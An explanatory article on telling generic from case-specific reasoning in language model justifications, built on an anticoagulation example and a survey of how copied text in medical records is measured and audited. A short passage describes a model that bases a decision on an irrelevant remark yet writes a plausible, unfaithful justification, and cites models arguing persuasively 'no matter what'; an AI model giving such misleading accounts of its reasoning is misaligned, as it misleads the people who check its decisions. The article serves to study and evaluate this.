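# Detecting generic rather than case-specific reasoning in language model outputs

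## What makes a justification specific to a case?

A generic justification gives reasons that would serve equally well for many other cases, including cases that call for a different decision. People have always written such justifications, but they have become a practical problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now ask these models to judge individual matters, such as whether to treat a patient, whether to accept a paper, or what caused an incident. A case is one such matter together with the facts the model receives about it. A model's justification is the reasons it states for its decision, before or after the answer. A model can produce a fluent justification for almost any case, so fluency is not evidence that the facts of the case influenced the justification.

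### Two patients and one sentence

Two 72-year-old men have high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, from where they can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Neither man has a mechanical heart valve or rheumatic valve disease. The first has never had a serious bleed, while the second had a brain haemorrhage three weeks ago, with no injury to explain it. The question for both is whether to give an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. For each man, a model writes that anticoagulation "should be weighed against bleeding risk through shared decision-making", meaning that doctor and patient decide together.

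The sentence is true, and it is relevant to both men. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* gives much the same advice for patients who have bled inside the skull, which is to balance the risk of another bleed against the need to prevent clots for each patient individually. The decision depends on that trade-off for both men. But someone who read the two justifications without the names could not tell which man had bled or what the model had decided, because the sentence fits "start today" as well as "not yet".

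Published guidance treats the two men differently. Doctors estimate stroke risk with a points score called CHA2DS2-VASc, which gives one point for an age of 65 to 74 and one for high blood pressure, so each man scores 2. Guideline Central's *Atrial Fibrillation 2023 Update*, a condensed edition of the American cardiologists' guideline, recommends anticoagulation for men who score 2 or more. That largely settles the first man's case. Guideline Central's *Atrial Fibrillation* gives separate recommendations that apply to the second man. Doctors may consider resuming the drugs four to eight weeks after a haemorrhage. Resuming them after one or two weeks is reasonable only for patients at very high risk of clots, such as those with a mechanical valve. The second man had his haemorrhage three weeks ago and has no mechanical valve.

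Newer evidence widens the gap between them. *Edoxaban Fails to Improve Stroke Risk, Increases Bleeding Risk After Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Livingston, 2026) reports on ENRICH-AF, a randomised trial of the anticoagulant edoxaban in 948 people with atrial fibrillation who had survived bleeding inside the skull. Over 28 months on average, 11.8% of those on the drug had a stroke or a clot elsewhere, against 12.8% of those without an anticoagulant, a difference that chance could easily explain. Major bleeding occurred in 11.6% of those on the drug and 5.2% of the others. Older evidence looked more favourable to anticoagulants. The *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance* cites a 2017 analysis of 5,306 patients in which those who resumed anticoagulants had about a third of the clot risk of those who didn't, and no more repeat bleeding. However, the underlying studies were retrospective, and the patients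 who resumed probably differed from the rest to begin with. The evidence on the second man's treatment therefore changed a good deal in a few years, but the model's sentence would have read the same before and after.

A case-specific justification for the first man could run like this:

> Start an anticoagulant. He is 72 and has high blood pressure, which gives a stroke score of 2, the level at which cardiologists recommend treatment for men. He has never had a serious bleed.

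And for the second:

> He should not be given an anticoagulant yet. His stroke score is also 2, but he bled into his brain three weeks ago, and he has no valve disease that would justify the drug this early. The decision should be revisited with his neurologist after the fourth week, using an MRI scan. Signs of amyloid angiopathy, a disease that makes the brain's vessels fragile, would favour closing off the pouch of the heart where most clots form.

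A doctor might disagree with the second version and think, given the results of ENRICH-AF, that this man should not have the drug in week six either. But unlike the sentence about shared decision-making, the second version contains specific claims she can check. The date of the haemorrhage, the state of the valves and the four-week figure could each turn out to be wrong.

This matters wherever people check a decision by reading the reasons for it, as supervising doctors, journal editors and safety investigators often have to. They rarely have time to redo the work, and finding an argument convincing is a poor substitute for checking it. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers prompted models to argue "no matter what", in at most two sentences, that an answer was plausible, and used a second prompt to have them argue that it was not. The paper reports that such rationales sway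 both people's and models' judgments of what is plausible.

### Dependence on facts

A justification is specific to a case when its reasons depend on the facts of that case and would change if those facts changed. The two longer versions are specific for this reason, not because they contain more detail than the model's sentence. The following sentence includes all the same details, but its reasoning would be the same without them: "In this 72-year-old man with high blood pressure and a haemorrhage three weeks ago, anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk through shared decision-making."

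A justification should depend on the decisive facts, those that should change the decision or its reasons if they were different. The second man's haemorrhage is clearly decisive, because without it his justification should become the same as the first man's. High blood pressure is less decisive. Without it, the first man would score 1, and the cardiologists would call anticoagulation "reasonable" rather than "recommended". Whether his fibrillation is intermittent or permanent is not decisive, because the same cardiologists base the choice of treatment on clot risk in either case. A justification that changed with the pattern of fibrillation would depend on an irrelevant detail of the case.

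A fact can also count both for and against a treatment. High blood pressure adds a point to the stroke score, which favours the drug. But poorly controlled high blood pressure is also on Guideline Central's list of factors that raise the risk of a second haemorrhage, which counts against the drug. A justification that merely mentions the second man's blood pressure doesn't show which way it counts, so a reader has to check how the argument uses a fact as well as whether the fact appears.

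A justification has to exclude the cases that call for a different decision, but it doesn't have to fit only one person. The second man's version would suit any man of his age and blood pressure who bled three weeks ago and has healthy heart valves.

For the same reason, a generic justification is sometimes the right one. Suppose the first man asks whether he could take aspirin instead. The cardiologists advise against substituting aspirin, and class it as harmful, for patients who are candidates for an anticoagulant and have no separate need for a drug like aspirin. The same rule applies to everyone in that group, so a model that gave a thousand of them the same two lines would be answering correctly. Tailoring the answer to each patient's age and blood pressure would wrongly suggest that those facts mattered. The rule doesn't cover patients who have a separate need for aspirin, so an evaluator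 has to know which patients the rule covers before calling repetition a defect.

### Correctness, wording and faithfulness

A justification can be specific to a case and still be wrong. "Because his haemorrhage was three weeks ago, the danger of another has passed and he can start today" relies on the decisive fact, but the guidance does not support its conclusion. The sentence about shared decision-making is correct, though generic. A test of specificity therefore cannot replace a test of accuracy, but a knowledgeable reader can at least catch a specific error.

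Specificity also doesn't depend on original wording. "Doctor and patient ought to balance the danger of clots and the danger of haemorrhage together" shares no words with the model's sentence but is just as generic. The stock phrase "anticoagulant withheld: intracranial haemorrhage within the past four weeks" might appear word for word in hundreds of records and still be specific in each, as long as people enter it only where it is true and remove it once the four weeks are over.

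Faithfulness, the degree to which a stated justification reports what actually produced the decision, is the property a reader is least able to judge from the text. Suppose the description of the second man had included a remark that the consultant dislikes anticoagulants, and the model advised against the drug because of this remark. It could still have written the careful paragraph about the haemorrhage, the valves and the fourth week. That paragraph would be correct, freshly worded and specific to the case, but unfaithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale earns a model credit for generating rationales, which can be useful in itself, but not for identifying the source of a decision.

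Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested several models on choices about affordable housing and found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices it focused on. The paper concludes that explanations need validating and are not evidence in themselves. Whether a justification comes before or after the answer is therefore worth recording in any evaluation.

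### The precedent of the medical record

Generic text was a problem in medicine well before it became one in language models. An electronic health record holds a patient's history, medications, test results and notes. Clinicians write a progress note on the patient's condition and plan at each visit or, in hospital, each day. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) trace the problem to this format, which software makers took over from the paper chart and which requires a new document for every encounter and a separate one for every author, even when little has changed. Clinicians paste in passages or use copy-forward, which carries some or all of a patient's earlier note into the new one. Templates add more text, and in some systems ticking a single box generates a long stretch of it. For *Copy Tools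 in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one American academic medical centre. A faculty member called the copying tools "a survival mechanism", and interviewees admitted to forgetting to update what they had copied. This is how the line "no history of bleeding" could remain in the second man's record for weeks after his haemorrhage.

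The usual name for the abuse of these tools is note cloning, which means reusing text from an earlier note, or from another patient's note, without adapting it to the present visit. Palmetto GBA's *Medical Record Cloning*, a notice from a company that handles claims for Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, defines it more crudely as text "worded exactly like previous entries". The rationale is that no one would expect a patient to have exactly the same problem, symptoms and treatment at every encounter. The company refuses to accept cloned notes as proof that a service was necessary, and claims back the money. The notice also covers overdocumentation, the addition of false or irrelevant detail so that a record appears to support more than it does. The sentence that included the second man's particulars but made no use of them has a similar but milder fault.

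Palmetto GBA's definition is based on wording, and like any such definition, it can fault accurate copying of facts about a patient that stay true for years. Steinkamp and colleagues found that about half of the text in one health system's notes was duplicated, and they regard copying as a rational response to badly designed software. They also note that their method missed paraphrase.

The medical precedent is still useful, because medicine has large archives of repeated text, methods for measuring it, and patients whose care depended on it. Language models produce stock text too. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) collected 1,976 explanations that models had given for their answers to psychological questionnaires, and began its analysis by removing recurrent boilerplate, such as remarks about the limitations of language models. A copied medical note presumably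 described the patient when someone first wrote it, whereas a model's stock sentence may never have described anyone. The model can also easily reword that sentence for each new case.

### Three comparisons

An evaluator can compare a justification with earlier texts on the same case, with texts on other cases, or with the facts of the case itself.

Comparing a justification with earlier texts on the same case shows how much is new, but this means little unless the evaluator knows whether anything decisive has changed. If the second man's justification today matches last month's word for word, something has gone wrong, because the haemorrhage happened in between. The same match may be harmless for the first man, whose condition is stable.

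Comparing a justification with those given in other cases relates more directly to the definition of a generic justification. The problem is obvious when the two men's justifications are read side by side, since the patients need different decisions but received identical reasons. Software can compare justifications across hundreds of cases, but it may flag a legitimate rule, like the one on aspirin, as a fault and count a paraphrase as new reasoning.

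To compare a justification with the facts of the case, someone has to list the decisive facts, then check whether the justification gets them right and whether its conclusion depends on them. This is slow and takes expertise. If the justification came from a model, the evaluator can also delete the haemorrhage from the second man's description, run the model again with everything else unchanged, and see whether the reasons change, which isn't possible with a doctor who has already met the patient.

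## How is copied text in medical records measured?

Most measures of copied text compare a patient's new note with earlier notes on the same patient. They report redundancy, the share of the new note that already appears in the earlier ones:

redundancy = duplicated words ÷ all words in the new note

The hard part of measuring copied text is deciding which words are duplicates. Shared single words are weak evidence of copying, because two notes on one patient will both contain "the", "pain" and the names of the patient's drugs even if a doctor typed each note from scratch. Researchers therefore look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words, or align the two texts and count what matches.

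### A worked example

Suppose a patient is in hospital with an infection. Yesterday's note reads "Patient stable on room air continue antibiotics plan discharge when afebrile", meaning he needs no extra oxygen and can go home once he has no fever. Today's note reads "Patient febrile overnight continue antibiotics plan discharge when afebrile".

With n set to 3, a program moves a three-word window along today's note, one word at a time, and searches yesterday's note for each run. Nine words make seven windows:

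| Window in today's note | In yesterday's note? |
|---|---|
| Patient febrile overnight | no |
| febrile overnight continue | no |
| overnight continue antibiotics | no |
| continue antibiotics plan | yes |
| antibiotics plan discharge | yes |
| plan discharge when | yes |
| discharge when afebrile | yes |

A word counts as duplicated if at least one matching window contains it. The last six words qualify, so redundancy is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. "Patient" opens both notes but doesn't count, because different words follow it.

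The important word, "febrile", is new. A fever on antibiotics postpones the discharge and may mean the drugs aren't working. But the score would also be 67% if the note said "Patient comfortable overnight", because the program doesn't account for meaning. The score also doesn't show whether anyone reconsidered the copied instruction to continue the antibiotics.

The score also depends on which note comes first in the comparison. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, in *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts* (2011), define redundancy as |A and B| / |A|, the information that texts A and B share divided by the information in A. Today's and yesterday's notes share six words, which make up 67% of today's nine words but only 55% of yesterday's eleven.

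### Long exact matches

In an early study, Hammond and colleagues (2003) compared the documents of 1,479 patients in the US Veterans Affairs health system, searching for much longer matches of at least 40 consecutive words. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) reports that, by this test, 9% of 167,076 progress notes contained copied text.

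Two people will almost never write the same 40 words in a row by chance, so a match nearly always means that someone copied the text or used a template. But the test misses a lot of copied text. Suppose a doctor copies a 60-word paragraph and updates one blood result in the middle. The unchanged runs on either side are 30 and 29 words long, both too short to count, so the test classifies the whole paragraph as original.

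The 9% is a share of notes, so a note with one copied paragraph counts the same as a note copied in full. Zhang (2013), in *Automated Methods to Extract Patient New Information from Clinical Notes*, reports that the number of copy events in the same study was more than half the number of documents, which is possible because one note can account for several copy events. Thielke, Hammond and Helbig, in *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, searched 167,076 Veterans Affairs records for copied physical examinations. They found that about 3% of all examinations were copied, but 25% of patients' charts contained at least one copied examination.

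### Aligning two notes

Alignment is less affected by small edits. A program lines up two texts and finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, called the edit distance. Text that matches without a change counts as duplicated. Wrenn and colleagues (2010) used this method to compare 1,670 notes from 100 hospital stays, line by line. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) gives the study's average redundancy as 78% for sign-out notes, which one doctor leaves for the next shift, and 54% for progress notes. Admission notes overlapped by 30% with the patient's other notes. An admission note is normally written first, so the overlap presumably comes from later notes that reused its text.

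Wrenn's method aligns the two notes from beginning to end, so it can miss copied text when the order changes. If a doctor moves the medication list from the bottom of a note to the top, the program can match the list or the text around it, but not both. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2011 that this kind of alignment would grossly underestimate redundancy. Their alternative splits each sentence into overlapping frames of five words, finds the best match for each frame anywhere in the earlier text, and averages the scores.

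They also checked the scores against human judgment, which Wrenn and colleagues had not done. Two physicians read 250 pairs of sentences and rated how much of the information in one was also in the other. Wrenn's method had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of their ratings. The five-word frames reached 0.82 once the program ignored very common words and treated different forms of a word as the same. Treating synonyms as equal made almost no difference. The two physicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, which left little room for improvement. But the physicians rated only how much information was shared, not whether the part that differed was important, which is the problem with "febrile" in the worked example.

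Cohen and colleagues used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, a method from genetics that finds the best-matching stretch within two longer sequences. They compared "Pt developed abd pain and acute cholecystitis" (the patient developed abdominal pain and acute inflammation of the gallbladder) with "Pt developed acute abd pain and cholecystitis". A count of shared words would give 100%, because both sentences contain the same words, but only 73% of the sequence aligns. The order matters because moving "acute" changes whether the note describes the inflammation or the pain as sudden.

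They applied the algorithm to notes on patients with chronic kidney disease at a New York hospital. Pairs of notes on the same patient had an average redundancy of 29%, but few pairs were close to the average. About 37% of the pairs had a similarity of 40% or more, and most of the rest had little or no repetition. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether repetition is spread evenly across the notes or concentrated in some of them, as it was here.

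Aligning every pair of notes in a large archive takes too long, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a faster method, fingerprinting. The program cuts each note into short pieces that don't overlap and counts how many pieces two notes share. The similarity of note B to note A is the number of shared pieces divided by the number of pieces in A. They built a less redundant collection by adding notes one at a time and leaving out any note that shared more than a quarter of its pieces with a note already in the collection. This kept 3,970 of 8,557 notes. In a sample checked by alignment, average redundancy between notes on the same patient fell from 29% to 9.8%. Building such a collection took about six minutes.

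Fingerprinting can miss copied text when the cuts fall in different places. If a program cuts both notes in the worked example into three-word pieces, today's pieces include "continue antibiotics plan", while yesterday's include "room air continue" and "antibiotics plan discharge". The notes share six words in a row but have no pieces in common. Cohen and colleagues limited this problem by restarting the cuts on each line. Their aim was also less demanding than judging a single note, because they wanted to stop copied notes from distorting statistics. In one case, a note copied five times was enough to make a nurse's surname and job title look like a significant medical phrase.

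### Ten-word windows

Steinkamp and colleagues applied the sliding window from the worked example, with n set to 10, to every note written about adult patients at Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system, from 2015 to 2020. These 104 million notes covered almost 2 million patients and contained 33 billion words. The program searched for matches in each patient's earlier notes, by any author, and in the earlier part of the same note. It marked 50.1% of the words as duplicates.

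A run of ten words is long enough to make chance matches unlikely and short enough to survive editing. In the 60-word paragraph with one updated blood result, the other 59 words still count as duplicated, whereas the 40-word rule finds none. Moving a section doesn't change the count either, because the program looks for each run anywhere in the earlier notes. But the method misses paraphrase and copied phrases of fewer than ten words. Missing paraphrase matters more now that software can reword a copied note. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports that when a language model did this, the main content stayed the same but the median word overlap with the source was only 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

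Steinkamp and colleagues also estimated where the duplicated text came from, assuming that the source was the most recent note containing the same words. They attributed 54.1% of it to the same author and 45.9% to someone else. Some of the text attributed to someone else may not have been copied from a colleague, since two doctors who use the same template produce identical text without reading each other's notes.

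The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be due to the study's design. The archive starts in January 2015, so notes from that year had fewer earlier notes to match than notes from 2020 did. Steinkamp and colleagues found that records with more notes had more duplication, levelling off near 60%. The hospitals also changed their inpatient record software in 2017. Copying probably increased, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

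### Searching for new information

A doctor reading a note usually cares more about what is new than about how much is old. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tried to identify new information directly. Four medical students read notes from 40 hospital stays in order and marked each sentence that added new, clinically relevant information, and a physician settled their disagreements. The students agreed on only 68% of sentences. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53. Some sentences are hard even for a person to classify. For example, "No acute events overnight" might be filler, or it might mark the point at which a patient began to recover.

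The program built a statistical model of the pairs of adjacent words in all of the patient's earlier notes. It marked a sentence as new if its word pairs were improbable under that model, and then applied rules about relevance. Vital signs such as temperature always counted as relevant, and note headers never did. The version that also matched related medical terms found 87% of the sentences that the annotators had marked, but only 62% of the sentences it selected were correct. Without that matching, the figures were 85% and 64%, so it hardly helped. The researchers found that clinicians seldom swapped one term for another. They either pasted a sentence unchanged or restated the information in a different form elsewhere in the note.

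Zhang and colleagues then ran the program on about 136,000 notes from 500 organ transplant patients. They defined redundancy as the share of sentences without new information, and found that it averaged 68.3% in inpatient notes and 60.7% in outpatient notes. Paediatric notes averaged 75% and surgical notes 55%. If the program made the same errors here as in the test, it would have selected about 40% more sentences as new than the annotators would have, so the true share without relevant new information would be higher.

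In the worked example, this method comes closest to what a doctor would want, because none of the word pairs in "Patient febrile overnight" appear in yesterday's note. But the score still depends on punctuation. If today's note counts as one sentence, redundancy is 0% because that sentence contains something new. If it counts as three statements, about the fever, the antibiotics and the discharge, redundancy is 67% because two of the three are old.

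*Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) treats each note as a summary of the one before and scores it with two measures normally used to grade automatic summaries. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, learned from large amounts of text, so that "heart" can match "cardiac". Average scores ran from about 43% to 65%. Both measures give one figure for how much of the old note remains in the new one, and another for how much of the new note was already in the old one. When the first is high and the second is low, the clinician has kept the old note and added to it, which a single redundancy score can't show. However, BERTScore may treat opposites such as "febrile" and "afebrile" as close in meaning because they occur in similar contexts.

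### Text provenance

The methods above infer copying from finished text. Software can also record text provenance, which is whether the author typed or pasted each character or a template inserted it. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) applies both approaches at a single academic medical centre in Oregon, which makes it especially useful for comparing them.

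The text comparison used notes from return visits and counted the words that appeared in the same order in the same author's previous note on that patient. Median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. This trend is easier to trust than the one at Penn Medicine because the centre used the same record software throughout and each note had one earlier note to match. The median note also grew from 401 to 642 words over the same years. A rough calculation combining the medians suggests that doctors were writing more new text, about 265 words per note, up from about 210, but that repeated text grew faster.

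Provenance data were available only for 2017 and 2018. In the average 2018 note, templates supplied 55.9% of the text, authors typed 29.4%, and they copied 14.7%. A hospital that saw only the 58.8% redundancy figure might have blamed copy and paste and restricted it, which would not have reduced the templated text. Rule and colleagues found that notes with more copied text were more redundant, as were notes with more templated text.

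The mix is different on hospital wards. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, examined 23,630 progress notes from 2016. According to the AMA's *Copy, paste, repeat*, the note writers had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%. The study's conference abstract, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, gives 50% copied and 33% imported. It counts an imaging report pasted into a note as copied, but the day's laboratory results as imported if the software filled them in.

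The mix of copied, typed and templated text also depends on who writes the note. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (2026) covers 60,127 notes. Residents, who are doctors in training, copied 50% of their text and typed 16%. The attending physicians who supervise them copied 17%, typed 26%, and relied mostly on templates. Residents' notes were more than five times as long as attending physicians' notes, and the copied share of residents' text rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% within five years.

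Provenance tracking detects pasted phrases of any length, including those too short for a ten-word window to catch. But the origin of a character doesn't show whether the information is new. A laboratory result that the software imported this morning may be the most important new fact in the note. And a doctor who retypes yesterday's plan from memory adds no new information, even though all of the text is recorded as typed.

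### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies' figures range from 9% to 78%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what each study compared and counted, not from differences between hospitals.

| Study | Compared with | What counts as copied | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | the patient's other documents | a run of at least 40 words | 9% of notes |
| Wrenn and colleagues | notes from the same hospital stay | aligned text | 54% on average in progress notes |
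| Cohen and colleagues | one other note on the patient | aligned words | 29% on average per pair |
| Zhang and colleagues (2017) | all earlier notes in the patient's record or hospital stay | a sentence with no relevant new information | 68.3% inpatient, 60.7% outpatient |
| Steinkamp and colleagues | all earlier notes on the patient, by any author | a run of at least 10 words | 50.1% of all words |
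| Rule and colleagues | the same author's last note on the patient | words in the same order | median 58.8% in 2018 |
| Rule and colleagues, provenance | no other text | pasted characters | 14.7% of text in 2018 |

Changing only the matching rule greatly changes the result for the two notes in the worked example. Word-by-word alignment gives 78%, because it matches "Patient" as well as the last six words. Any window from two to six words gives 67%. A window of seven words or more gives 0%, because the longest shared run is six words long. Steinkamp's ten-word window would therefore count today's note as entirely new, although two-thirds of it repeats yesterday's in order.

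The measured amount of copying also depends on how much earlier text the program checks. If a doctor wrote a sentence in March, dropped it in April and pasted it back in May, it counts as new when the program checks only April's note but as copied when it checks the whole record. This probably helps explain why Cohen's average for pairs of notes is so much lower than Steinkamp's figure, although the patients, note types and matching rules also differed.

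Studies also differ in how they average. Steinkamp and colleagues pooled all the words in the archive, so a 3,000-word note counted ten times as much as a 300-word one. Rule and colleagues took the median across notes, so each note counted equally. They also left out notes that had no similar earlier note to repeat, namely those from first visits and those that followed another author's note.

Studies that count notes with any copied text can still report very different shares. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) cites a hospital audit in which 92.7% of residents' progress notes contained copied content, about ten times the share in the Veterans Affairs study. Residents at that hospital may well have copied more than the Veterans Affairs staff did, but a stricter definition of a match in the Veterans Affairs study could also explain much of the gap. Separating the two explanations would require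 running the same method on both sets of notes.

### Earlier notes on the same patient

Apart from provenance, every method in the table compares one patient's notes with each other. This suits the researchers' problem, that old text builds up in a record and hides what has changed, but it is a poor way to find text that would fit many patients.

The sentence from the example of the two men with atrial fibrillation, "anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk through shared decision-making", has ten words, just enough for Steinkamp's window. If it appeared once in each man's record, the program would count it as new both times, because it never compares one man's notes with the other's. The program would flag the sentence only if a doctor repeated it for the same man, and it would just as readily flag a repeated sentence that was accurate and specific about his haemorrhage.

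Cohen and colleagues compared notes of the same type on two different patients and found an average redundancy of 2.9%, and never more than 8%, against 29% for notes on the same patient. The contrast surprised them because all the patients had chronic kidney disease, and they concluded that most of the repetition within a record came from copying and pasting rather than from medical content. However, they excluded notes that follow a template, such as laboratory reports, where text shared between patients is most likely. The average could also be low even if a few stock sentences appeared in thousands of records, because each would make up only a small part of a long note.

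Searle and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on a patient's earlier notes. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on clinical notes and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts each next word more accurately. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the average information, in bits, that each word or part of a word carries. Perplexity was 29.57 for ordinary web text (about 4.9 bits), 9.58 for the notes of stroke patients at a London hospital (about 3.3 bits) and 3.15 for notes from American intensive care (about 1.7 bits). The intensive care notes therefore carried roughly a third as much information per word as the web text. Because the model was trained on notes from thousands of patients, a phrase that doctors use for everyone would score as predictable even in a patient's first note, but so would a standard phrase that is true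 of the patient and decisive for treatment.

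## What have audits of copied notes found?

Auditors have checked whether notes are true of the patient and whether they support the treatment, which measures of redundancy don't show. Medicare's auditors check whether a note justifies the payment that a doctor or hospital has claimed, while researchers compare copied statements with test results, drug records and orders.

### How Medicare's contractors define cloning

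Medicare uses private contractors to process and check claims. It covers a service only if the patient needed it, and the note is often the main evidence of that need. One contractor, Palmetto GBA, defines cloning as text worded exactly like previous entries, which includes repetition within a record. *Cloned Documentation Could Result in Medicare Denials for Payment*, a notice from the contractor National Government Services, also includes documentation that is "exactly the same from patient to patient".

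A note that would fit any patient is not evidence that a particular patient needed the service. National Government Services treats cloned notes as misrepresenting medical necessity because they lack "specific individual information for each unique patient". Like Palmetto GBA, it refuses payment for such notes and reclaims money already paid, whether the text came from software, a preprinted form or handwriting. The argument dates back to at least 2012, when Penn quoted the same passage in *Cloned EHR notes lead to denials, CMS contractor says*.

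The company does allow some reuse. A doctor who took a patient's history at an earlier visit needn't write it out again, as long as the record shows that someone reviewed it. A note that nothing has changed, with the date and location of the earlier entry, is enough.

The contractor Noridian came closest to describing a generic justification. The Rheumatologist quotes its guidance on templates that insert whole paragraphs into a note. Noridian's reviewers kept finding that different patients' notes contained the same paragraphs about the cause of a disease, the standards of practice and the general goals of treatment. Noridian accepted that this information was useful, but called the paragraphs "generalizations" and gave them no credit. It would presumably have treated the model's sentence about shared decision-making the same way.

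### Overdocumentation

Medicare pays more when the doctor does more during a visit, so padding a record with false or irrelevant detail can raise the payment. Software can pad a record without anyone intending it. *Use of cloning in electronic records*, guidance from the American insurer Priority Health, gives the example of a clinician who ticks "normal" for the digestive system. The software may then add "abdomen soft" and "normal bowel sounds", even if nobody listened to the patient's abdomen.

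Physicians Practice (2025) quotes a more serious allegation against the wound-care company Vohra. The company's record software allegedly added pre-programmed text that looked like the doctor's own observations about the patient and the procedure, though the doctor had supplied none of it. If that is right, an auditor who searched those notes for patient-specific detail would have found plenty of text that looked like it.

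### Why one claim seldom reveals copying

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined whether anyone was checking for these practices in *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013). Inspectors sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received federal payments for adopting electronic records, and 95% replied. Only 24% had a policy on copy and paste. Of those policies, 61% left it to the person pasting to confirm that the text was accurate, and 21% required a citation of the original source. About half of the hospitals couldn't restrict or switch off the feature.

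These figures date from early in the adoption of electronic progress notes, when only 4% of the hospitals had fully introduced them and most still used a mixture of electronic, handwritten and dictated notes. Some hospitals may have had no policy on pasting because their doctors had little opportunity to do it.

The hospitals' audit logs could have helped. An audit log automatically records who opened or changed a patient's file, and when. In 44% of hospitals, it also recorded how text got into the file, for example by typing or pasting (a form of text provenance). The eight hospitals that the inspectors visited used their logs to protect privacy, for instance to catch staff looking up a celebrity's file, but none used them to look for fraud.

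The following month, HHS OIG's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) presented a survey of 18 Medicare contractors. Eight processed claims, six investigated fraud and four recovered overpayments. HHS OIG asked the contractors whether they could identify copied language and overdocumentation, and whether they used providers' audit logs.

| Contractors | Copied language, electronic records | Copied language, paper records | Overdocumentation, electronic records | Used audit logs |
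|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims processors | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Fraud investigators | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Overpayment recovery | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Of the 18, 15 said they could identify overdocumentation in electronic records, but only 9 said they could identify copied language. HHS OIG explains the gap by noting that the record behind a single claim can reveal overdocumentation, such as a full-body examination for a sprained finger, but seldom reveals copied language. To find copied language, one reviewer may have to compare several claims from the same patient or provider.

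HHS OIG suggests that fraud investigators may do better than the other contractors because they are more likely to look at several claims together. The figures for paper records fit this explanation, but those for electronic records don't, since exactly half of each group said they could identify copying in them. Electronic records lack handwriting and other clues to authorship, which may be why all six investigators could identify copying in paper records but only three could in electronic ones.

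The survey was small and relied on what contractors said about themselves. HHS OIG didn't verify the answers or test contractors on records with known copying, so we don't know how much copying they would have found. The three contractors that used audit logs could in principle have looked for pasted text directly, but HHS OIG describes them using the logs only to check that nobody had altered a record after the date of care and to confirm that entries were authentic. HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare direct all its contractors to use the logs. The agency agreed only in part, saying that reviewing logs takes special training and doesn't suit every case.

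Numbers, like sentences, need to be compared across several notes. DecisionHealth's *Contractor medical director* (2026) reports a warning from contractors' medical directors that recording the same time for every patient encounter can raise suspicion in an audit. An entry of "30 minutes" is unremarkable in one note and may well be accurate, but the same entry in forty consecutive notes suggests that nobody checked the time. A clinic with fixed half-hour appointments could produce the same pattern honestly.

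Someone who reads only one justification from a language model can mistake a stock sentence for a considered judgment, because the repetition is visible only across cases. A contractor with only one claim has much the same problem.

### Checking copied text against primary data

Comparing notes with each other can show that text is generic or old, but an auditor needs a source other than the notes to show that it is wrong. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan and colleagues, April 2026) reports an audit of this kind, using notes from a medical intensive care unit at one academic centre.

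They randomly selected 180 residents' notes from 2022, 15 from each month, and excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day. In the remaining 173, the record software highlighted the copied text and masked everything else. One reviewer compared the copied statements with primary data from the 24 hours before the note's final revision. The data included laboratory results, imaging reports, signed orders, consultants' recommendations and the record of drugs given.

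The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the 173 notes, an average of about three per note, and sorted them into three types:

| Type of error | Definition | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | the note leaves out something that was done | a patient had an active order for the antibiotic ampicillin, but the plan didn't mention it | 320 |
| Commission | the note gives a different action from the one in the data | the note said staff were withholding the drug quetiapine, but the patient was still receiving it | 143 |
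| Temporal | the statement is no longer accurate | the note said blood oxygen had improved and the heart drug dobutamine was stopping, but oxygen had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug | 58 |

Of the 521 errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, where doctors interpret the findings and say what they intend to do. This is the part of a note most like a justification. All 173 assessments and plans contained copied text, and 79 of them included text by another author. In 18 notes, the whole physical examination came from someone else's note.

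Temporal errors were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Omissions and errors of commission had no significant relation to the share of copied text. We would expect a broader relation if copying caused most of these errors. The difference makes some sense, because a statement that was true on Monday can become false by Wednesday just by staying in the note, whereas a doctor can also forget to mention an antibiotic in a freshly typed plan.

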